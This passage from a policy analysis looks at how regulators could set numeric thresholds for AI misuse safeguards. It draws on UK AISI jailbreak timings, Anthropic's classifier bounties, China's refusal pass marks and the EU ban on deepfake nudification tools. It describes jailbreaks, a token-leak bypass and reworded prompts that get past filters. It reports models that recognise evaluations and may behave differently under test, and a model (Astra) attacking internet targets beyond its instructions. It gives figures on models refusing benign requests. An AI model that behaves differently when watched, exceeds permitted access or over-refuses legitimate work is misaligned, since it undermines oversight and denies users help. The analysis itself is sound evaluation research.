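The time needed to jailbreak a model varies a great deal with the subject. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a UK AISI researcher gave times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer that published only its longest time would misrepresent the system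 as a whole.

More capable models don't reliably have stronger safeguards, so a regulator cannot assume that safeguards will improve as models do. Using data from a public attack competition, UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

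Expert time is also an imperfect measure. One team took seven hours, but another might have needed two or 20. Better attack software can let experts do more in an hour, so seven hours in 2025 may not be comparable to seven hours now. A novice would take far longer than an expert to invent an attack, as UK AISI points out, but could copy a published one in minutes. UK AISI also warns that its measure counts any answer that complies, even one that is wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

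### Anthropic's bounty studies

A public bounty draws more testers than an expert team has. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers against written rules. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as the answers of a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours, and nobody submitted a jailbreak that got past the classifiers on all ten questions.

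If each active participant counts as one trial, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. Participants spent an average of 26 hours each. The result is impressive, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product.

Anthropic's first system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack but was impractical, so the researchers built a version that people could use. In automated tests, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. As of early 2025, human red-teamers had not attacked this version.

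Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap by running bounties on systems with low refusal rates. They used eight questions and counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The table compares the systems from both studies. The two 2025 rows cover different systems, so the failures in one can't be paired with the refusals in the other.

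| System | Testing | Failures | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 4,720 hours by people | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | Not reported |
| 2025 practical version | Automated attacks | Under 5% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% on top of the model's own |
| 2025 design, rebuilt for the 2026 study | 695,000 queries by people | 13 high-risk | 0.073% | Baseline for the 2026 study |
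| 2026 final system | 198,000 queries by people, over about 1,736 hours | One high-risk, which took 30 hours to find | 0.05% | 3.5% of that baseline |

The drop in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The final system had 0.005 high-risk failures per thousand queries, while the rebuilt older design had 0.019, almost four times as many. If the two were equally robust, chance alone would still produce a split of the 14 failures at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues had also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and given testers practice questions. The higher reward and the practice questions probably made the test harder for the new system to withstand, which counts in its favour.

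A rate of one failure in 198,000 queries can understate the share of harmful requests that get through, because anyone who finds a working attack can reuse it on other questions.

Two groups of attackers got very different results against an intermediate version of the system, and a developer could truthfully have reported either one. No bounty participant found a single jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

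Testers also need to attack the version of the product that customers use. In the 2025 study, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

### Naming the attacker in the threshold

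The same safeguards can pass a test against one group of people and fail against another, so a threshold should specify the attacker's skill, time and access. For example, a rule might require that no more than 1% of experienced testers, each working for 40 hours through an ordinary paid account, get detailed answers to most questions in a secret set.

Safeguard tests need to account for how people access a model, because companies often sell one model in several forms, some with looser filters for vetted customers. GovAI recommends that developers report on safeguards separately for each major form. Attackers can also retrain an open-weight model. The secret questions need to be chosen carefully too, because they can differ widely in difficulty. In the 2025 bounty, attackers got past the safeguards on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

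Proving that a safeguard's failure rate is below a set limit takes many hours of human testing. A 1% limit requires about 300 testers, even if the safeguard never fails during the test. At 40 hours each, they would work 12,000 hours, about two and a half times the estimated total for Anthropic's 2025 bounty. A 0.1% limit would take 120,000 hours. For the gravest harms, a regulator who starts from a limit on deaths may arrive at a failure rate far too low for human testers to demonstrate.

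The regulator could instead set the threshold in hours and require, for example, that an expert team fail to find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. This test is affordable, but part of the uncertainty shifts to estimating how many attackers would keep trying for longer than that, and there is little evidence on this.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for evaluation. The institute's introduction to them, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, argues that clear problem statements and evaluation frameworks help drive progress. A clear problem statement matters even more when permission to deploy depends on the evaluation, because a developer that can choose which kind of attacker to consider after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its safeguards stop.

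### Over-refusal as the second half of a threshold

A system that refused every request would pass any test that only checks whether it refuses harmful ones. A threshold for safeguards must therefore also limit how often they block legitimate requests.

Most filters score each exchange and block those above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. For their practical version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on over-refusal, then chose the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was that over-refusal could rise by at most half a percentage point on a public dataset of real multi-turn conversations. A regulator could use the same method with its own limits, or set the permitted failure rate first and measure the resulting over-refusal.

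*BioFirewall* (2026) reports that refusal rates differed widely among three Claude models screening 844 records of biological sequences, some of toxins and some benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the benign ones, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the two larger models behaved this way on all requests. Out of a million requests, Sonnet 5 would stop about 83 of the 100 harmful ones and block 376,000 legitimate ones. Opus 4.8 would stop 76 and block 66,000. For each extra harmful request it stopped, Sonnet 5 would block more than 40,000 extra legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 may not actually stop more harmful requests, since the difference between the two models on toxins is within the experiment's margin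 of error. It would still score higher against a threshold that counted only harmful requests.

The rate at which a safeguard refuses harmless requests, like its failure rate, means little unless the developer states what kind of requests were tested. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that a guardrail's rate of false alarms changed with the difficulty of the harmless requests. It treats the results on deliberately difficult requests as a worst case that nobody should expect in normal use. Ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones much less than a set of biological sequences does, so a safeguard would wrongly refuse a far smaller share of them.

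An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is one query in 2,000, including any harmful queries that the system was right to refuse. If the mistaken refusals fall mainly on chemists and biologists, those users may face a much higher rate than the average. Sharma and colleagues did find a more noticeable increase in false alarms on chemistry questions. A good threshold would have one over-refusal limit for general traffic and another for the professions whose work is closest to the dangerous subjects.

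Some over-refusal is avoidable. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test by SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, that measures both how often models answer dangerous prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. Experts with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when the user is a member of the general public, although they may answer some of these for verified researchers. They should always answer the other 144. Across 52 models, the share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, while even the most restrictive model answered 75% of the harmless ones. The most cautious models did refuse more harmless prompts, but mostly ones close to the boundary.

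SecureBio concluded that a clearer definition of the boundary could reduce the trade-off. The test has limits as evidence for a licence. It doesn't yet include jailbreaks, and even a model that answered all 144 harmless prompts could, by the 3/n rule, be refusing up to 2% of similar ones.

Developers sometimes accept over-refusal temporarily. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. If a rule set no limit on over-refusal, a company would have little legal reason to reduce that friction later, though it would still have a commercial reason.

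### Records of real use

Once a product is on the market, the developer can measure over-refusal directly. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 0.05% figure by running the final system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. Records are much weaker evidence on failures, because a harmful request that gets past every safeguard may leave no sign. A low count of known misuse could therefore reflect poor monitoring rather than effective safeguards.

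Records can show how quickly a developer detects and repairs a failure, and that speed may matter as much as the failure rate before release. Suppose attempts at misuse arrive evenly through the year and the safeguards stop them all until somebody publishes a jailbreak that always works. If the permitted failure rate is one in 1,000, the developer would use up its allowance for the year about nine hours later.

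The deadline for fixing a jailbreak has to depend on the harm it allows, because nine hours of access is little use to someone who needs months to build a weapon but is enough to make fake sexual images. OpenAI says it has a round-the-clock programme for investigating new jailbreaks and checks new models against old jailbreaks. To judge such a programme, a regulator would need to know when each attack first worked, when the company learned of it, and when the fix took effect.

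### Results that go out of date

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 2025 bounty. In the 2026 study, red-teamers found four that worked on all the questions against a rebuilt version of the same design, after an average of 27 hours each. They succeeded partly because the rebuilt version was far less strict. But Cunningham and colleagues also identified two kinds of attack that exploited weaknesses in the design itself, so the original confidence had rested partly on people not yet having tried those attacks.

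Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. In the three months that SecureBio spent finishing its test, Google added new refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which increased its refusals of dangerous prompts by almost 30% without affecting how it handled harmless ones. The safeguards on GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 got worse over the same period, and those on Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A certificate issued at the start would have been wrong for three of the four models by the end, though for Gemini it would have understated how well the safeguards worked.

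A test result goes out of date when the developer changes the safeguards, even to fix them. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The six-hour figure applies to a version that OpenAI has since changed. A threshold should therefore tie each result to a specific version of the whole system and require a new test after a significant change, a serious published jailbreak or a fixed period, whichever comes first.

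### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave more cautiously than it does with customers. Refusal training is vulnerable to this problem because the model itself produces the refusals.

AI models now often recognise that they are being evaluated. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, tested Astra in six simulated settings, and OpenAI published the results. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way, given how often Astra recognised the evaluation and how little time Apollo had for testing.

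OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognition in 9.6% of them, far less than in Apollo's settings but well above the 0.76% in the original records. Astra took 53% fewer seriously unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of recognition, the reduction was about 57%, so recognition does not seem to explain the improvement. But this check only detects recognition that a model writes down, and OpenAI also found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning more than earlier models could.

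A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In simulated hacking exercises, UK AISI found that Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the whole setting might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the test exaggerated the danger, but UK AISI could not yet tell whether it had.

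Replaying real tasks reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test. Testing filters separately on recorded conversations also helps, because the main model can't change its behaviour in them. For the model's own refusals, a regulator could ask developers to report how often the model recognised each test and its failure rate in the remaining runs. If a model had no failures in 3,000 trials but recognised the test in half of them, only 1,500 would count, and the upper bound on its failure rate would double from 0.1% to 0.2%.

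## China's numerical pass marks for generative AI services

Chinese officials test most chatbots and image generators before the public can use them. Under the national standard behind this process, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of improper requests and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate ones. But these thresholds are less binding than they seem, and meeting them isn't enough to get a service approved.

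### From the Interim Measures to the standard

The binding law is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA's archive of AI laws has an English copy. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", act against discrimination, and respect other people's privacy, reputation and intellectual property. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

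The article on filing doesn't require providers to do this before launch. An earlier version, AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, required them to submit the assessment "before" serving the public. The final article refers instead to older rules on recommendation algorithms, which give providers ten working days after launch to file. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, expects public services to complete the process before they launch.

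The pass marks come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. One stated purpose of the standard is to support filing, testing and evaluation, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so missing a pass mark does not in itself break the law.

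Most of the numbers have an even weaker status within the standard. Its main text has only two percentage limits. At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be acceptable, and developers may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The 95% and 5% marks for refusals are in an appendix that the Chinese original, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels as informative. The main text only requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

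The standard's predecessor, a February 2024 technical document known as TC260-003, worded the same pass marks as requirements in its main text. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces it in English. A provider that missed a requirement could explain why and describe how it planned to meet it. Three responsible managers had to sign an in-house assessment.

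### What the assessment measures

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, on socialist core values, has eight risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading obscenity or false information. The second has nine kinds of discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as using someone's likeness without permission, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

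Developers write three banks of questions and update them at least once a month. The largest, with at least 2,000 questions, covers all 31 risks. The other two have at least 500 questions each, one made up of requests that the model should refuse and the other of requests that it should answer. The assessor then draws random samples:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
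| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
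| Requests that the model should refuse | 300 questions from the bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Requests that the model should answer | 300 questions from the bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The 90% mark allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. It applies to the model's raw output, before any filtering. The standard separately requires providers to monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. The finished product may therefore do much better than the model alone, but the standard sets no pass mark for the product.

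### What 300 questions can show

A model passes the refusal test if it wrongly answers no more than 15 of the 300 improper requests. If it answers each one with probability q, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives its chance of passing:

P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(300 − k), summed from k = 0 to k = 15

Here, C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 300 requests the model answers. The results for different models are:

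| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 92% | 3% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 97% | 98% |

The test reliably stops a model that refuses only 90% of improper requests, but a model that refuses 94%, which should fail, passes more than a quarter of the time. If its developer tried three fresh samples and reported the best, the model would have a 63% chance of passing. A model that refuses exactly 95% should pass, but it has a 43% chance of failing.

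A model that correctly refuses 285 of 300 requests scores exactly 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 92% to 97%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 95%, a regulator would have to require 292 correct refusals, or just over 97%. The same calculation applies to over-refusal, so a model that refuses 6% of legitimate requests also has a 28% chance of passing that half of the test.

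These figures treat the sample as a random draw from all the improper requests people might make. If the bank has only the minimum 500 questions, the sample includes more than half of them and measures performance on that bank more precisely. A model that refused 94% of all 500 questions would pass about 17% of the time. But users also ask questions that aren't in the bank, so the wider uncertainty is the relevant one.

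A model can also pass on average while failing completely on one risk. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of the 17 risks it covers, so a single risk can make up just 4% of a 500-question bank. A model that answered every improper request about terrorism and refused all the others would get about 12 questions wrong in a sample of 300, and would usually pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but would need far more than 20 questions per risk to be reliable.

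### How companies file

Generative AI services go through what lawyers call "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Providers file their algorithms with the central CAC and the generative AI service separately through its provincial office. The algorithm filing is largely a formality, but the service filing is much harder because officials test the model themselves.

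Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes the steps. A company gets a form from the provincial office, assesses its own model, and submits the results with its test questions, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules and user agreements. It also provides test accounts, some with the product's added filters and some without, so officials can examine both the model and the complete service. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If satisfied, it sends the application to the central CAC for another review and technical assessment. A company that fails at the central stage has to file again.

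崔, 范 and colleagues (2026) add in *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide for companies, that the central CAC brings in experts and consults other authorities, including those for industry and public security. They allow about five months for preparation before the official review: one for data, two for training and two for adjustments. Beijing requires an on-site test before it gives a company the main form, and Guangdong also runs an on-site pre-test. Local governments also reward companies that complete a filing. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, for instance, pays them 1 million yuan.

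Officials often expect more than the standard's minimums. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97%, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft that the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The higher rate makes statistical sense, since a model with a true refusal rate of 97% would almost always pass the 300-question test.

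The Wall Street Journal reported still larger numbers in July 2024, in an article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. According to its sources, the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help companies pass the test.

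### Registration or licence

Formally, a company files information and the government accepts it, and the Interim Measures deal with administrative permits in a separate article. Scholars have disagreed about how filing works in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices, not obtain a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials treated the process more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

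Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, compared the two views using official documents and interviews with several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The accounts sometimes conflicted, and some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced its tests to other organisations. But on the main point, the evidence supported Sheehan's view that officials can test a model before launch, make the company adjust it over several rounds, and keep it offline until they are satisfied. The later guides describe much the same process.

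The filing works as a licence for a company launching its own public chatbot. Unlike with an ordinary licence, the government publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside government can work out the rejection rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really "fail", because it can always adjust its model and try again. A company that keeps having to try again may have no formal refusal to challenge.

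An application that uses an already filed model without altering it goes through a process much closer to registration. The company registers with the local office and does not need to submit a security assessment report, though officials still test the application.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and another 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There had been 190 full filings in August 2024 and, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 at the end of 2025. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full process to high-risk models. The growth since then could mean officials have become more efficient, or that they check each service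 less thoroughly.

Regulators enforce the filing requirement, but some companies launch without filing and evade it for a while. In 2025, officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that had not filed or registered, and gave them a deadline to do so. Shanghai's regulator ordered three websites to remove AI features, then opened penalty cases against them for restoring the features without passing the assessment. The CAC took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

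### What the numbers are good for

The main benefit of the pass marks is predictability. Developers, including small companies, can run the published tests before applying, without having to guess what a phrase like "sufficiently reduce" means. The tests are also cheap enough to use on more than a thousand services, whereas expert red-teaming on the scale of Anthropic's bounties would be too expensive.

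The limit on over-refusal is also valuable because it stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. The model can't avoid politics either, because the questions a general-purpose model should answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs".

But the refusal test only checks whether the model answers, while the test of its output counts politically unacceptable answers as failures. Together, the tests reward models that discuss politics in approved terms. The study *Controlling information in the age of AI* put the same questions in Chinese to three Chinese chatbots and found that all three strictly followed official government narratives. The pass marks don't fully explain this, since the Interim Measures also require providers to uphold socialist values, and officials run their own tests.

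A high score is therefore weak evidence of safety as the term is used elsewhere in the AI debate. Some of the 31 risks, such as terrorism, invasions of privacy and the misuse of someone's likeness, would worry regulators almost anywhere. But the refusal test covers only the first two groups, which combine political content with violence, obscenity, false information and discrimination. TC260-003 included an instruction for developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The current standard has no such clause, although its category "other content prohibited by laws" could cover some of these uses.

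A more general weakness is that applicants control the test. Developers write the questions, run the assessment themselves or choose who runs it, and decide whether each answer is acceptable. The standard also encourages them to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but doesn't require them to keep a separate, unseen set for the final assessment. A developer could train its model on the same questions it later uses to show that the model is safe. Bit Wise points out that the assessment doesn't require anyone to try to jailbreak the model.

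Officials' own tests are the best answer to this criticism. If a company has trained its model to pass familiar questions, unfamiliar ones from the regulator may expose the problem. On this view, the published assessment is a minimum that screens out unprepared applicants, and the real examination comes later. This arrangement is reasonable, but it loses much of the predictability that was the main argument for publishing numbers. Companies know the minimum mark but not how officials will test them, and the public can't check how demanding the official tests are.

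The pass marks also have no stated connection to a level of harm. The standard includes no estimate of how many people will make improper requests, how much an answer would help them or how much damage would follow. It allows the same 5% failure rate for all 17 risks in the refusal test, whether the request promotes terrorism or insults people from a particular region. The limit in the invented example of an attack that kills 50 people was one in 1,000. A 5% failure rate is 50 times that, even before counting repeated attempts.

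This may be acceptable for most of the content on the list, because one offensive answer usually does limited damage, and filters and account suspensions provide further protection. Stricter marks would also have drawbacks. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some Chinese officials are reluctant to regulate chatbots too heavily for fear of falling behind.

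A government with different priorities could use China's test format without adopting its political content rules. It could write its own secret question bank, set a separate pass mark for each risk and test the complete product. For the most serious harms, though, it would need to require a failure rate much lower than 5%, which would take more than 300 questions to verify.

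## The European Union's ban on systems without adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes

Unlike China's standard, the EU's rule on sexual deepfakes targets one specific harm and sets no pass mark. Lawmakers added it to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists forbidden practices such as social scoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the amended article. Point (ba) covers systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

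On their own, these two points could outlaw almost any capable image generator, because a determined user might get it to produce a forbidden image. Paragraph 1a narrows them by turning the ban into a conditional permission.

### What counts as forbidden material

The numbered recitals in the regulation's preamble give the lawmakers' reasons. They create no duties by themselves, but they guide how judges and regulators interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Recital 12 contains most of the detail on this ban.

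An image is realistic if it shows the person's face or body credibly, even in an absurd scene. A lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A humiliating fake picture of a colleague in underwear therefore falls outside the ban unless it shows sexual activity. Paragraph 1b also exempts changes to an existing nude photograph that expose nothing more, such as better lighting, but this exception does not cover child abuse material.

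The person in the picture must consent to the making of that picture. A company may still sell a tool for adults who want intimate images of themselves, but under recital 12 the tool should reliably collect the depicted person's consent and be able to prove it.

The ban on using a system is much narrower than the ban on selling one. It applies only to those who set out to make the forbidden material, so a business that uses a badly protected generator for holiday brochures does not violate it. The Act's definition of a "deployer" also excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour at home would normally be liable under criminal or civil law instead.

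### Two invented image generators

For a company that sells an image generator, paragraph 1a works as a sequence of three questions:

1. Is making the forbidden material the system's intended purpose? If so, the company may not sell it, whatever safeguards it has.
2. If not, do the system's design, training, capabilities or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification? If they do not, the system is lawful.
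3. If they do, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse? It is lawful only if it does.

Suppose a clothes retailer offers a tool called Wardrobe. Shoppers upload a photo and choose garments from a catalogue, but cannot type instructions. The developer removed nude pictures from the training data, and its testers could not make the tool produce an intimate image without retraining the model on thousands of new pictures.

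Another company sells Paintbox, a general image generator that accepts any photo and typed instruction. It refuses plain requests to undress someone, but reworded requests succeed in one in 20 attempts. The company does not check finished images.

| Question | Wardrobe | Paintbox |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose? | No, it shows clothes | No, it makes images of all kinds |
| Foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification? | No, a user would have to retrain the model | Yes, a user only has to reword a request |
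| Adequate safeguards? | The question does not arise | Probably not |
| Result | Lawful | Probably unlawful |

Intended purpose is the easiest test to apply, because the Act defines it by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A site that advertises itself as a clothes remover fails this test. If its owner renames it a photo editor and rewrites the advertising, it may pass, but it would then fail for lack of safeguards.

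"Reproducible" is harder, because the article does not define it. The term presumably covers a phrase that works every time and excludes an image that appears once in a million attempts. Paintbox lies between the two. If attempts are independent, a user who makes 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success, and typing 20 requests takes a few minutes. A regulator would have good grounds to call that reproducible.

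Wardrobe's position is less secure than the table suggests. Suppose a shopper discovers that photographing a transparent garment makes the tool draw the body underneath, and posts the trick online. That outcome is now foreseeable and anyone can reproduce it, so the retailer needs adequate safeguards even though it hasn't changed the product.

Suppose Paintbox's provider adds a classifier that inspects every finished image, opens a channel for complaints, and has testers make 3,000 varied attempts to produce forbidden images, none of which succeeds. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. This is a large improvement, but neither the article nor the recital indicates whether 0.1% is low enough. If users made 50,000 attempts a month, a rate of 0.1% would still produce 50 forbidden images of real people each month.

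Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that, for general-purpose generators and chatbots, the EU's ban applies to the part of the system that produces the forbidden content. A chatbot company that couldn't protect its image editor could therefore switch off the editor and keep selling the chatbot.

### When safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 gives examples of measures for every stage of a system's life rather than a compulsory list. During development, a company can clean the training data and train the model to refuse requests for forbidden images. Once the system is in use, safe prompt design, checks on incoming requests, output controls, and filters that classify content can block these images before anyone sees them. The company can also restrict who may use a function and for what purpose. Abuse detection looks for users who repeatedly try to generate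 forbidden images, and "notice and action" mechanisms let people report an image for the company to act on.

The measures have to be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably either prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If every generator on the market had poor filters, a provider could match the state of the art and still fail, because its filters would not make the forbidden output unlikely enough.

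"State of the art" could mean the best method that researchers have published, the best that any company sells, or what careful companies usually do, and these standards could differ greatly. It is unclear whether a small free app would have to copy a filter that cut another company's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% but doubled its computing costs. The app's owner could argue that measures only have to be reasonable for the specific system, but the recital does not mention cost.

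Even the best-known companies' safeguards may not be a safe benchmark. Koever cites OpenAI and Google as examples of providers that block requests for nude or sexual images of a person, but notes that users can get around the blocks. Under Recital 12, foreseeable circumvention counts against the provider if the workaround requires no significant technical modification, so Paintbox's owner could not excuse its failures by blaming users for rewording their requests.

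The recital is also in some tension with the article, because it accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output, while the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. The original Paintbox stops 95% of attempts, which is a large reduction, but few people would call it reliable prevention. EU courts do not allow a recital to override the text of an article, so a provider that relies on the recital takes a risk.

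The word "demonstrably" affects who has to produce the evidence. An authority that wants to fine a company would normally have to establish the infringement, which here includes the lack of adequate safeguards. But a company without test results will struggle to show that its safeguards work. A sensible provider will therefore keep records of its tests, a comparison with rival products, and a log of every reported failure and how long it took to fix.

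Testing whether a model will produce child abuse material is difficult because the tester has to try to produce it. The AI Act does not apply to testing before a product goes on the market, but testers must still obey other EU law. Point (bb) has an exception where national law provides a defence, but Koever describes the exceptions as very narrow and gives law enforcement as an example. A company may therefore have much better evidence about fake nudes of adults than about child abuse material, the most serious material the rule covers.

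When users get around the safeguards after release, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how it was distributed. A company that runs its generator through a website can fix it for everyone and monitor misuse, subject to privacy law.

On the day the ban began, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes them as a supplement to its existing guidelines on prohibited practices and invites comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply at least five weeks before the guidelines could be final. Even the final version will not settle what "adequate" means, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

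### Fines and the first enforcement steps

Jarovsky points out that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized enterprises is the lower of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, while for larger companies it is the higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could have to pay up to €3.5 billion, and one with €10 million up to €700,000. Many dedicated "nudifier" sites are probably small, so the heaviest fines threaten the general-purpose companies, which are also the easiest to find.

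National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, are the main enforcers of the ban. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which according to Koever has received more than 40 new posts for its tasks. The Commission's AI Office enforces the ban for systems within its remit and has opened an online complaint tool for them. People and organisations can also go to court directly.

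In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

The Commission first put pressure on the companies that help people find the apps. On 2 December it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to request information from Meta, from Apple about its App Store, and from Google about its app store and search engine. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Starting with these companies is sensible because the Commission already supervises the big platforms, while an app's maker may be anonymous or far outside Europe.

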